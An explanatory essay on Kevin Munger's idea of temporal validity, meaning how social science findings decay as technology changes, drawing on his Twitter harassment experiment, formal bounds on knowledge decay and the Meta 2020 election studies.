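# Kevin Munger's concept of temporal validity and the study of fast-moving AI

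## What temporal validity means and where the idea came from

Kevin Munger is a political scientist who studies digital media and holds the chair in computational social science at the European University Institute in Florence. Since 2019 he has argued that social science findings become less useful for predicting the present and the future as the world changes, and that this happens fastest where technology changes fastest. He calls this loss knowledge decay. Temporal validity is his term for how well a finding holds at a later time than when researchers produced it. He developed the idea for research on social media, but it also clearly applies to research on AI systems, which developers replace within months.

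### The Twitter experiment

The argument's terms are easiest to explain with one of Munger's own experiments. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger 2016), he searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for white men who had aimed an anti-black slur at another user and whose tweets were regularly offensive. He found 242 and randomly assigned some to a control group. The rest received a reply from a bot, an account that Munger controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people. There were four kinds of bot: the name and cartoon portrait suggested either a white or a black man, and the account had either at most ten followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

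A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome. Here the intervention was the reply and the outcome was how many times a day a man used the slur. In the first week, men who received a reply from a white bot with many followers cut their use by 0.26 a day more than the control group did. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer distinguish it from zero. The other three kinds of bot produced no significant reduction.

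Munger also recorded whether each man showed his real name or face. This is a covariate, a measured characteristic of a person or setting that may change the size of an effect. He had expected anonymous users to care less about a rebuke, but the reduction appeared only among the 158 men who gave no identifying information. Among the other 84, a rebuke from a black bot with few followers increased the use of the slur. Munger warns that the men chose their own degree of anonymity, so some other trait may explain the difference. Still, anyone predicting the effect of the same rebuke on a different group of users would need to know how many of them were anonymous.

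A study has internal validity if it correctly estimates an effect for the people, place and time it studied. There is good reason to think the experiment does, because random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups before the treatment. The main weakness is that about one man in seven stopped or nearly stopped tweeting publicly, at similar rates with and without a rebuke. Munger counted these men as having stopped using the slur, and his estimates shrank slightly when he instead assumed they had kept using it as before.

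External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, places, treatments or times. It includes whether the rebuke would work on women, on Facebook, or on Twitter three years later. Temporal validity is the form of external validity that concerns time, as in the last of these examples. It is separate from the fading of the effect over two months. If a rebuke wore off in two months for users in 2015 and in the same way for users in 2025, the finding would be very durable.

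Munger gave his code to several fellow graduate students who wanted to adapt his method to their own questions. Munger (2025), in *Metascience Manquè*, recalls that they followed his protocol precisely, but Twitter suspended their bots almost immediately because it had become stricter about automated accounts. His colleagues never got far enough to look for an effect, so he separates their problem from the replication crisis, the discovery that many published effects, above all in social psychology, fail to reappear when other researchers repeat the study.

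The story is an anecdote, without dates or a count of the failed attempts, and it supports a narrower claim than the one Munger later made. Harassers might have responded to a rebuke in later years exactly as they did in 2015. But the means of delivering it had disappeared, so the finding lost most of its practical use to anyone hoping to reduce harassment the same way. Munger has since generalized the point, arguing in *Against Replication* that "perform the same procedure" has a clear meaning in natural science but rarely does in social science. Mixing baking soda and vinegar gives the same result in any classroom, while a job-training programme varies in class size, teaching skill and time of day, even between cities trying to run the same programme.

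In 2019 he applied the lesson to his own kind of work in "The Limited Value of Non-Replicable Field Experiments in Contexts with Low Temporal Validity", an article in the journal *Social Media + Society*. He argued that one-off field experiments, which study people in their ordinary surroundings, were worth less than he had thought. His discipline had rewarded such work. The bot experiment had won a best-paper award from a section of the American Political Science Association in 2018.

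### Adding up local findings

Munger's wider target was a research programme that had transformed economics and political science. In a September 2019 draft of *Knowledge Decays*, he describes how the "credibility revolution" turned researchers away from statistical models of global phenomena and towards designs that isolate a single cause. These designs include randomized trials and natural experiments, in which chance or an administrative rule assigns the treatment. Each study gives a trustworthy answer about one population at one time and place, and general knowledge was supposed to come later from combining many studies. Munger quotes Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, who proposed judging the programme by the range of settings in which researchers could reliably predict an effect.

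Findings proved hard to generalize even from one place to another. Munger cites a study by Allcott of one intervention repeated at ten sites, with 508,000 households in total. When Allcott used some sites to predict the effect at others, the error was about ten times the statistical uncertainty of the original estimates. Dehejia and his co-authors did better with census data on family size from 166 country-years (one country in one year), although their models generally needed data from more than 50 country-years to make unbiased predictions. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that the emphasis on internal validity has allowed researchers to neglect external validity.

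Munger's own contribution is to treat the passage of time as a source of error. "As internally valid studies accumulate, the world changes," he writes in the draft. On his account, social science has succeeded only to the extent that new knowledge arrived faster than old knowledge decayed. Knowledge about offline subjects can decay too. Western political scientists spent much of the mid-twentieth century learning to interpret the Soviet Union's secretive communications, and much of that expertise was useless after 1989. Munger concedes that other sources of error are more pressing for most questions in social science, but he considers the passage of time a first-order problem in research on online behaviour.

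### Internet time

In the draft, Munger credits David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, whose 2012 article "Social Science Research Methods in Internet Time" had already made two of the same points. Karpf argued that the internet was spreading and acquiring new capacities at an unprecedented rate, and that many of the most robust research methods assume that all else stays equal, which is not true online. He advised researchers to be open about the flaws in their data and to put up with makeshift methods.

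Karpf later connected the two ideas in a 2019 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Why Understanding the Digital Citizen Proves So Difficult*. He observes that a television or telephone from 1950 works much like one from 2000, while the internet of 2019 barely resembles that of the 1990s. His example is Robert Putnam's warning, in *Bowling Alone*, that the internet was keeping Americans at their desks and away from their neighbours. Later studies often found that internet use strengthened offline ties. Karpf does not call this a refutation, because Putnam may have been right about the 1990s, when going online meant sitting at a desktop computer and tying up the phone line. The later studies would then show only that his claim had stopped being true. But almost any failed claim could be defended this way, unless somebody measured the same thing in both periods.

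The pace of change also varies. In the same year, Karpf returned to his 2012 premise in *Something I No Longer Believe* and asked whether internet time was slowing down. Munger allows in his draft that the internet may be approaching maturity in the West. In a later interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Karpf described a long period in which the same few giant platforms remained fixed objects of study. He dated its end to 2022, when interest rates rose and technology stocks fell. If he is right, a finding about Facebook from the mid-2010s may have aged slowly for some years and then quickly, so its year of publication alone is a poor guide to how reliable it still is.

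Another precedent came from economics, where Rosenzweig and Udry wrote of "temporal external validity" in 2016. Munger knew of no other work that used the term. They showed that several prominent studies had collected data in a year of unusually good rainfall, which inflated the effects the studies reported. Researchers can in principle use past records to estimate how rainfall varies. Munger was more concerned with changes that have no past record, and this concern became the basis of his formal argument that no amount of old data can guarantee a prediction.

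### Four situations for research

The draft turns Karpf's point about "all else equal" into a two-by-two table, based on whether the treatment effect and the make-up of the population are each assumed to stay the same over time. Each combination of assumptions requires a different research design.

| | Effect is stable | Effect changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Population is constant** | A: a single study, on a sample that contains every relevant kind of person | B: frequent studies, on samples that contain every relevant kind of person |
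| **Population changes** | C: frequent studies of a representative population, with a record of its demographics | D: frequent studies of a representative panel that researchers keep updating |

Munger's example is incumbents' electoral advantage, which he defines as the difference between the vote share a politician wins as the incumbent and the share the same politician would win otherwise, all else equal. In box A, one good study of this advantage in each relevant group would settle the question permanently. Munger thinks box A's conditions hold in chemistry and physics but never for human behaviour.

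In box B the advantage itself changes over time. This has happened in the United States, where scholars attribute the change to the nationalization of politics or to the greater supply of information online. Researchers could build a predictable change into their estimates, but Munger doubts that anyone could have fully foreseen these developments. The remedy is to repeat the study often, and researchers still know which kinds of people to include.

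In box C, the advantage stays fixed within each group while the mix of groups shifts. Suppose a study measured the advantage separately for white and black incumbents. If their proportions change, a researcher can reweight the old results. But if Asian incumbents enter the population for the first time, only a new study will help, because the original included none.

Box D drops both assumptions, and Munger calls it the real world of social science. There, researchers no longer know which characteristics to record. He argues that the location of an incumbent's constituency made no difference to the incumbency advantage until broadband reached some areas before others, and then location became essential to record. Researchers therefore need a panel, a group of people they question repeatedly, to see how effects change within individuals. They also need theory, often built by studying unfamiliar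 groups, to decide whom to add to the panel and what to ask.

The boxes are idealizations, and the draft does not keep to them strictly. Munger says that box A never fits human beings, but also that the internet has pushed much offline research from box A into box B. This makes sense only if a stable effect can be a good enough approximation for a while. Offline, he expects effects to shift faster than populations, because human life cycles slow demographic change. The table is therefore more useful as a set of questions about speed than as a classification. Munger comes close to saying this when he writes that the crux of his argument is that information technology has changed the meaning of the word "frequently". A study that goes through grant applications, fieldwork, rejection and revision takes years. For research on incumbency, he proposes automating data collection and analysis so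 that researchers can update an old result at little cost. Even then, the United States holds a presidential election only every four years, and he thinks our ability to predict the results may already have peaked.

Boxes B, C and D all depend on repeating a study, and Munger's colleagues had been unable to repeat his even once. The table also does not cover treatments that a company can discontinue. Partly for reasons like these, the draft ends with a call for more descriptive research, which is cheaper to keep up to date.

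### From the draft to the 2023 article

By the time Munger presented *Temporal Validity* at a conference in 2022, he had added evidence to it. He simulated how a social science accumulates knowledge, using a database of some 32,000 randomized experiments that a media firm had run between 2013 and 2015. The database was almost certainly the archive of the publisher Upworthy that he and three co-authors had described in 2021. He concluded from the simulation that temporal validity was already a first-order problem.

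The published version, "Temporal Validity as Meta-Science", appeared in the journal *Research & Politics* in 2023. Metascience is the study of how scientists work and how they might work better. In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a critical reply in the same journal, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) summarize the article's practical message as being that researchers should pay attention to how fast knowledge decays in different subject areas, and should accept that deciding which questions matter is a human judgement. Munger describes a similar purpose in his 2024 essay *The Incoherence of Science Reform*. He explains that reformers had been issuing rules about rigour as if they were commandments, and that he wanted them to weigh each rule's benefits against its burdens. Applying this reasoning to fast-moving subjects led to the article's most contentious claim, that a subject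 where knowledge decays fast enough is "too expensive for rigorous causal knowledge". Jang and colleagues quote this claim in order to reject it.

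## The theoretical argument and the objections to it

Munger's 2023 article centres on a deductive argument with three premises, which Jang and colleagues quote. The first is that external validity requires knowledge of the target, meaning the people and circumstances to which somebody wants to apply a finding. The second is that the target of a prediction lies in the future, and the third is that we cannot have knowledge of the future. If all three are true, nobody can establish that a finding will hold later. Munger concludes that the existing methods for external validity, the inherited institutions of social science and the aim of making predictions contradict one another.

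The argument goes back to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no number of past observations logically guarantees the next one. In his 2019 draft, Munger illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from daily experience that the farmer brings food, until the farmer comes to slaughter it on Christmas Day. But Hume's problem applies equally to chemistry, so it cannot explain why research on online behaviour should face special difficulty. Munger's more specific explanation concerns a condition in the statistics of generalization.

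### The support condition

Munger takes his model of generalization from Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, three economists who in 2005 used past job-training programmes to predict how programmes elsewhere would perform. For example, a researcher who has measured the effect of training on early school-leavers and on graduates in one city can predict its effect in a second city by reweighting the two results by each group's share there. Munger's example of white and black incumbents uses the same method.

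This works only if the training is the same in both cities, no unmeasured difference between the cities matters, and every kind of person in the target city also appeared in the original study. The last assumption is called the support condition, or overlap. Formally, if a researcher pools the two cities, the probability that a person with covariates x comes from the target city must stay some fixed margin away from both zero and one. A probability of one would mean that people of this kind live only in the target city, so the study contains no effect to assign to them.

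If the support condition fails between two cities, researchers can leave out the unmatched group or run another study. Munger argues that it always fails between the past and the future, because new characteristics keep appearing. His example is censorship before the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through the Middle East in the early 2010s. Censorship used to give governments favourable media, but it stopped doing so once enough people had camera phones and internet access. Pooling every study of censorship up to 2000, or running more studies in those years, would have produced no observations from a country full of smartphones, and no one would have thought to record smartphone ownership.

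The example illustrates the logic well but is weak evidence. Munger does not estimate how effective censorship was before and after smartphones, and he rejects the simple view that Twitter caused the revolutions.

Munger uses r for the speed at which new covariates appear, but defines it inconsistently. In the draft, r is the shortest time before a new covariate appears, which would make it small in a fast-changing field, yet he also writes that technological progress increases r. It is clearer to define r as the number of relevant new covariates per year and the interval between them as 1/r, so that faster change raises r and shortens the interval. For example, r is 2 if a new covariate appears every six months and 0.05 if one appears every twenty years. Knowledge decay is a separate quantity, because a new covariate makes an old finding less useful only if it alters the effect and enough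 people acquire it.

If everyone acquires it, no one in the new population matches anyone in the old studies, and the formal model treats all earlier knowledge as worthless. Munger calls this claim extreme. People can still reason from the most similar case they know, and he accepts that such judgements of similarity are unavoidable. The draft's conclusion is therefore narrower than the three steps suggest: "non-parametric approaches cannot achieve temporal validity". Non-parametric approaches let the data determine the relationship between variables, with little theory. They belong to what Munger calls agnostic inference, which makes as few assumptions as possible about how the world works. He writes that researchers need theory for new situations.

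### What experiments assume

Jang and colleagues object to the 2023 article's account of agnostic inference, which presents randomized trials as "fully agnostic", with no modelling assumptions about the structure of the world. But an experimenter must at least assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome (no interference) and that the treatment has no hidden variations. The first assumption would have failed in Munger's Twitter experiment if a man in the control group had seen a bot rebuke a friend and had cut back on slurs himself. Without these two assumptions, a researcher can still test whether the treatment had no effect on anybody, but cannot say how large the effect was. Jang and colleagues therefore prefer an agnosticism that is sceptical of assumptions to one that claims to make none.

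Munger seems to agree. According to a note in Jang and colleagues' article, he told them privately that the passage gave the usual case for treating trials as the "gold standard", not his personal view. He attributed that case to Aronow, Robins, Saarinen and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*. Jang and colleagues, who include Aronow, reject the attribution. The 2021 paper argued instead that trials have an advantage because the researcher knows each person's probability of receiving the treatment. Munger had already conceded the main point in a footnote to his 2019 draft, where he wrote that experimenters who claim to do without a model of the world are using one they have not examined. Dimmery and Munger (2025) go further in *Enough?*, a response to a later version of the Aronow paper, arguing that an experimenter already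 makes strong assumptions by dividing the world into a treatment and a control condition.

The objection still matters for the three steps, because if all causal estimates rest on assumptions, a researcher cannot dismiss a prediction merely because it does too. However, assumptions about the future are often harder to defend. An experimenter can make the assumption of "no interference" more believable by choosing participants who have no contact with each other. Munger could not have designed his 2015 study to make Twitter more likely to tolerate bots in later years.

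### Useful knowledge and predictable change

Jang and colleagues also deny that a finding loses its value when the size of an effect changes. They cite Herbert Simon, who held that science looks for simple patterns, or "laws of qualitative structure", that help people search for answers. Simon described the germ theory of disease as advice to doctors to look for a microorganism when they encounter a disease. The advice is valuable even though many diseases do not involve one. Jang and colleagues also cite the anthropologist Franz Boas, who wanted to understand particular societies and how they were changing before looking for general laws. A researcher like Boas would have more reason to study an effect quickly if it were soon to disappear.

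Munger's argument largely does not apply to Boas's kind of knowledge, because an accurate account of a society in 1920 does not need to predict anything, and Munger had himself acknowledged that social science has goals other than prediction. Simon's advice, however, does concern future patients. It has lasted because it predicts very little, which suggests that vague claims keep their temporal validity longer than precise ones. Neither example settles Munger's complaint about the cost of rigour in fast-moving subjects. Jang and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably tell in advance which results will prove useful. That is a good reason to fund a variety of work, but it does not show that an expensive experiment on a short-lived platform feature is worth the money.

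Their most constructive objection is that much social change consists of people adapting, and researchers can study how they adapt. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasting models fail in the long run partly because people learn and change their behaviour, and that economists should therefore study people's incentives. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity similarly tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. For example, when American authorities published death rates from surgery, hospitals gained a reason to prefer healthier patients, and researchers believe that sicker patients suffered as a result.

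Jang and colleagues apply this to AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Developers have a strong incentive to adapt their models to well-publicized tests such as MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Anyone could have predicted from this incentive that a high score on a famous test would become weaker evidence of general ability, though not how capable models would be five years later.

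This kind of reasoning about adaptation helps most when the actors and their options are already known. Lucas thought that outsiders could predict people's responses only if the outsiders and the people had a similar view of the shocks to come, and Jang and colleagues admit that this is "far from a modest condition". The smartphone example did not meet it. A researcher in 2000 who understood that censorship works by controlling who can reach an audience could have predicted the effect of giving everyone a connected camera, but would first have had to imagine that everyone would get one.

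### Whether the future can be known

Whether the three steps work depends on what "knowledge" means. If it means what data can guarantee without further assumptions, we have no knowledge of the future and the conclusion follows. But in this strict sense we also can't know that the job-training results apply in a neighbouring city, because that requires assuming that no unmeasured difference matters, so time would be no greater a problem than distance. In the everyday sense, we know a good deal about the future. Most of the people who will vote in the next election are already adults, and their ages are on record. The argument then fails because it is false that we cannot know the future. Either way, Munger needs a further reason to treat time as special.

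*Enough?* gives a theoretical argument. Dimmery and Munger observe that a trial estimates an effect for one sample of people, at one site, for one version of the treatment, at one time. Researchers can replace some assumptions with the hard work of gathering suitable data, which statisticians call shoe leather. They can choose people at random from a population, and in principle sites too, but they cannot choose times at random. Nobody can run an experiment before thinking of it, and nobody can guarantee that an institution will run it with a probability of 5% between 2200 and 2210, when, they write, "we will almost certainly be dead."

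This identifies a real difference, but it is smaller in practice than in principle. A team could run an experiment in randomly chosen months over the next two years, and the results would represent that period once it was over. As Dimmery and Munger recognize, randomly sampling from every possible version of a treatment is hardly more feasible than randomly sampling from every future date.

Munger's argument therefore establishes that past data alone cannot guarantee that a finding will hold. It gives no estimate of how wrong a prediction is likely to be, and a finding without a guarantee could still be accurate for decades.

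### Bounds on decay

Munger and Dimmery (2025), in *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, take up the question of size. They calculate how far an effect could move under assumptions of varying strictness. Munger has called this the best and most important paper he has written. Dimmery (2026), in *Social Science without Generalization*, gives the basic formula for the largest possible change between an old population and a new one:

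L × (t₁ − t₀) + M × W₁(p₀, p₁)

The M term covers changes in who belongs to the population. M is the most that the effect can differ between people who are one unit apart on a covariate. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the old population, p₀, and the new one, p₁, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both the share of people who move and how far they go. Moving a tenth of the population by one unit can therefore change the average effect by at most a tenth of M, and adding up all the movements gives a limit of M × W₁. The L term covers drift, where the effect changes over time for people whose characteristics stay the same.

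In an invented example, a leaflet about an election raises scores on a 100-point knowledge test by 6 points among people who do not use chatbots and by 2 points among people who do. Chatbot use then rises from 20% of the population to 60%. Later, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) appear, and 30% of the population adopts them. Among the other 70%, the split stays at 40% non-users and 60% chatbot users.

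| | Effect of leaflet | Original study | After chatbots spread | After agents spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-users** | 6 | 80% | 40% | 28% |
| **Chatbot users** | 2 | 20% | 60% | 42% |
| **Agent users** | unknown | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| **Average effect** | | 5.2 | 3.6 | depends on agent users |

The spread of chatbots poses no serious problem for the formula. If the covariate is 0 for non-users and 1 for chatbot users, then M is 4, because the two effects differ by 4 points. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4, because 40% of people have moved by one unit. The formula allows a change of at most 1.6 points, and the average falls by exactly that much, from 5.2 to 3.6.

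Agent users violate the support condition because the original study included none, so reweighting the old results can't provide an estimate of the effect for them. If that effect is assumed to be within 4 points of the effect for chatbot users, it is between −2 and 6, and the average effect for the whole population is between 1.92 and 4.32. Without such an assumption, only the range of the test's scale limits the effect for agent users, and the population average could be anywhere from about −27 to 33.

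Drift widens the range further. If effects can change by up to half a point a year, the range after three years is 0.42 to 5.82. After almost four years it includes zero, so the researcher can no longer be sure that the leaflet helps.

The Wasserstein distance has the advantage of remaining defined when the two populations do not fully overlap. But the data alone do not determine L and M. Past studies may suggest plausible values, yet the largest difference seen so far may not be the largest possible, which is Hume's problem again. In practice, then, with these bounds Munger ends up close to the position of Jang and colleagues, since he states his assumptions and works out what follows from them.

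Munger takes the results as a warning. In the abstract of a later talk on the same work, *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Temporal Extrapolation* (2025), he and Dimmery describe the bounds as "quite wide" and report that effects have varied over time by more than published margins of error would suggest. They call for more quantitative description, meaning research that measures what is happening and how much without estimating causal effects. In the leaflet example, a cheap survey could establish that 30% of people now use agents. That would reduce the uncertainty, but finding out how the leaflet affects those people would still require another experiment.

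### Predicting the direction of an effect

Other political scientists have responded to the difficulty of generalizing by setting more modest goals. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish between generalizing the size of an effect and generalizing only its sign (whether it is positive or negative). They treat time as one part of a study's context, alongside differences in people, treatments and outcomes. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, give agreement in sign a formal role in their account of how evidence accumulates across studies. Their short book *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* sets out the assumptions researchers need to combine results, including assumptions about whether the studies measured the same thing.

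An old finding can stay useful for longer if researchers ask only for the sign of the effect. In the leaflet example, the size of the effect is very uncertain once agents arrive, but every value from 1.92 to 4.32 is positive. That might be all a campaign needs to know to decide whether to print leaflets, but a campaign comparing leaflets with television advertising would need to know more. Dimmery regards the turn to signs as a retreat. It also only delays the problem, because enough drift would eventually make the sign uncertain too.

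### Anchor trials and continuous experiments

In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues at Amazon (2026) propose updating old results, instead of bounding them, by using other experiments as anchors. Suppose a company compared advertisements A and B in January, found a difference of 5 points, and wants to estimate the difference in July. It didn't repeat that trial, but it did compare advertisements C and D in both months, and their difference fell from 4 points to 2. If the change of season affects all advertisements in the same proportion, the difference between A and B should also have halved, to 2.5 points.

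If the company never repeated a comparison exactly, it can use a single advertisement that appeared in both months and see how the average response to it changed. This estimate is more precise because averages are less noisy than differences. But it also assumes that only the date of measurement matters, not the time since people saw the advertisement. Parikh and colleagues tried both methods on the headline experiments in the Upworthy archive. The single-headline method was more precise but biased when elapsed time mattered, and the repeated-comparison method followed the true effects more closely.

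Their mathematics supports Munger's central claim. They prove that without some assumption linking different treatments, the effect at the later date could be any number and still fit the data. Assuming only that effects change gradually leaves a range that widens in proportion to the time since the last trial, much like the drift term in Dimmery's formula. They get a precise estimate by assuming that a shared influence acts on all the treatments, which no one can check from two dates alone. This assumption is plausible for seasonal demand but would be much less so for smartphones, which may have weakened censorship without weakening other methods of political control to the same degree.

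The method also needs at least one anchor trial at the target date, so it cannot predict July's result in January. It turns an old result into an estimate for the present, which is often what a decision-maker needs.

Dimmery would rather give up generalization and keep experimenting. He describes a trial of ways to recruit people for a survey, which he ran as an intern in 2015 across 200 countries and 32 languages. The effects varied between countries in line with a well-known measure of individualist and communal values. When he repeated the trial on a larger scale in 2017, the variation had disappeared. He now thinks that poor translations, not culture, had caused it, and that the translations had since improved. Repeating the trial corrected a mistaken explanation as well as an outdated estimate.

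In his formal version, an institution keeps testing small changes to a policy and moves in whichever direction works better. Under certain mathematical conditions, its average performance approaches or exceeds that of the best single policy it could have kept throughout, even if the world changes unpredictably. Each experiment needs only internal validity. The guarantee means less in a fast-changing world, where any fixed policy may perform badly. The institution must also agree on what it wants to maximize and control the system it is testing. Large technology companies can often meet both requirements, but academics studying the companies' platforms usually cannot.

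## What experiments on platforms, voters and AI tools show

Dimmery's continuous experiments make most sense for subjects that change quickly. For subjects that change slowly, one good experiment may be enough for years. Munger's preprint *Contained and Uncontained Experiments*, released in June 2026, is about how to tell the difference. As he explains in *I still don't think you need to vacuum every week*, an experiment is contained if researchers can plausibly "perform the same procedure" and expect the same result. They expect the result of an uncontained experiment to vary, and they repeat it to learn how the effect differs across times and contexts. He considers laboratory experiments generally the most contained, survey experiments less so, and field experiments the least.

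Munger offers three ways to judge whether an experiment is contained. The pragmatic way is to consider what a scientific community expects. As Rubin explains in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*, if a contained experiment gives a different result when repeated, researchers take this as strong evidence of a problem. If an uncontained experiment does, they look for some difference in the context or the execution. Like Karpf's defence of Putnam, that response could excuse almost any finding that fails to replicate. Another way is to ask how much information it takes to specify the procedure.

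The temporal version is easier to check independently, because it compares how fast an experiment runs with how fast its subject changes. An audit of YouTube's recommendations is uncontained in this sense, because the company could change its algorithm from one minute to the next. A study of how kindergarten affects lifetime earnings is also uncontained, because the results take decades to arrive, even though kindergartens may hardly change.

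This comparison of speeds leaves out findings that change behaviour once people hear about them. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen suggested in 1973, for example, that people who learn that crowds of bystanders rarely help a person in trouble may become more willing to help. Running such an experiment faster would not make its result last longer, because publishing the result causes the change.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

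Around the American presidential election of 2020, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran field experiments on social media. They altered what consenting users saw and surveyed them about their politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the team showed half of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this half saw, against 53.7% in the control group.

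The team found no measurable effect on eight outcomes concerning people's attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, so the experiment could have missed only small changes. Nyhan and his co-authors add that the experiment could not capture the cumulative influence of years on Facebook.

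Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested the more drastic treatment of taking people off the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, collects the main estimates. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not significant once the team corrected for testing many outcomes. Leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations.

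Two other experiments changed the feed for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not change significantly. Another team removed all reshared posts. According to Iyer, this cut the amount of political news people saw, again without a detectable effect on polarization.

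Munger's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2025) gives a mixed answer. He regards the project as the peak of this kind of social science in craft and ambition, so its limits matter to him. The experiments produced precise numbers about platforms that have since changed, and in *Metascience Manquè* he writes that the experiments "obviously cannot be replicated". Allcott and his co-authors concede part of this, saying they do not know what the effects would have been in another year or outside an election period.

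Munger also judges the project by what he calls poetic validity, or how coherently researchers turn concepts into measurements. He faults its use of "echo chamber", which means exposure to like-minded sources in one paper and the social processes that select what people see in another. Two experiments could therefore support different conclusions about echo chambers even if their findings are consistent. The passage of time doesn't cause this inconsistency, but the inconsistency makes later comparisons harder, because a researcher who wants to know whether echo chambers have weakened must first know what the original team measured.

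His most telling example is the effect of deactivating Facebook on votes. Deactivation changed the study's measure of net votes for Donald Trump by an estimated −0.026, which could matter in a close election, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold that the team had set in advance to guard against false positives. Researchers could repeat a cheap laboratory experiment with more people, but nobody can rerun the 2020 election, and the project cost Meta some $20 million to $25 million, so the question remains open. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project, left a similar question open. It found no detectable effect of removing political advertisements on knowledge or polarization, but had too little statistical power to rule out effects on turnout or vote choice.

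### A control group that changed

The chronological-feed experiment also shows how a platform can change during a study. Guess and his co-authors compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but Meta altered that algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a criticism of the paper in *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election.

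Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi's team found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess's team had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under the algorithm than in the chronological feed. A rough calculation suggests that without the temporary changes, the algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%, roughly half the published figure. If the share in the chronological feed is 100, the share under the algorithm was about 59, and undoing a 24% fall raises that to about 78.

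That calculation relies on the uncertain assumptions that the emergency measures caused the whole fall, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and his co-authors note that the periods do not match exactly and that the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. They also suggest that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate. Still, another paper from the Meta project, which Iyer summarizes, found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around when such measures took effect.

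Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The critics object that the system changed during the study and that the paper did not report the change. The two groups are still comparable because they were randomly assigned, so the experiment may correctly estimate the effect of a chronological feed against whatever Facebook was running that autumn. But it is uncertain what the control condition was and whether it still exists. Some Facebook employees say that the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. Bagchi and colleagues, citing Munger's 2019 article, call the episode a vivid demonstration of the importance of temporal validity.

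The experiment on like-minded sources ran over the same three months, but the share of like-minded content in its control group stayed stable. A platform can change quickly in one respect and hardly at all in another, so the relevant speed is how fast the particular thing a study compares is changing.

### How much effects vary over time

The Meta experiments cannot show how much their effects drift over time, because each took place once. The evidence of drift that Munger and Dimmery report comes from an empirical example in their paper on bounds, where variation over time tended to "dominate" the published uncertainty. A published margin of error accounts for chance in how people were assigned to groups during one study, but not for the possibility that the effect will be different next year.

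Whether drift dominates sampling error depends partly on the size of the studies, though, because only sampling error shrinks as a sample grows. With 23,377 participants, the experiment on like-minded sources could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so a drift of 0.03 would outweigh its sampling error while remaining trivial for most purposes. In a study of 200 people, the same drift would be small relative to the sampling error. The finding that drift dominates is therefore good evidence that published margins of error are too narrow for predicting the future, but weaker evidence that old findings are useless.

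Differences in design can also make two studies look like evidence of drift. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Unlike the Meta teams in 2020, they changed affective polarization. But they studied a different platform and targeted hostile posts, whereas Nyhan's team had reduced everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs. Each experiment might have produced the same result in the other's year. The 2024 experiment is easier to repeat because its method reranks posts without the platform's cooperation.

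### Effects that have lasted

Researchers have repeatedly tested the effects of leaving Facebook, with fairly consistent results. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. Its results for well-being and news knowledge agreed with earlier research, and the average gain in well-being across the studies was 0.05 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that, in the American experiments of 2020, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram.

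Munger's statement that the Meta experiments cannot be replicated is true of those that altered feeds, which required Meta's help and its 2020 algorithm. But the deactivation experiment needs only people who will log out for money, and it produced much the same results in another country two years later. Deactivation removes the whole platform, so changes to individual features may matter less. However, two years is a short gap, and the results that agree are small average effects.

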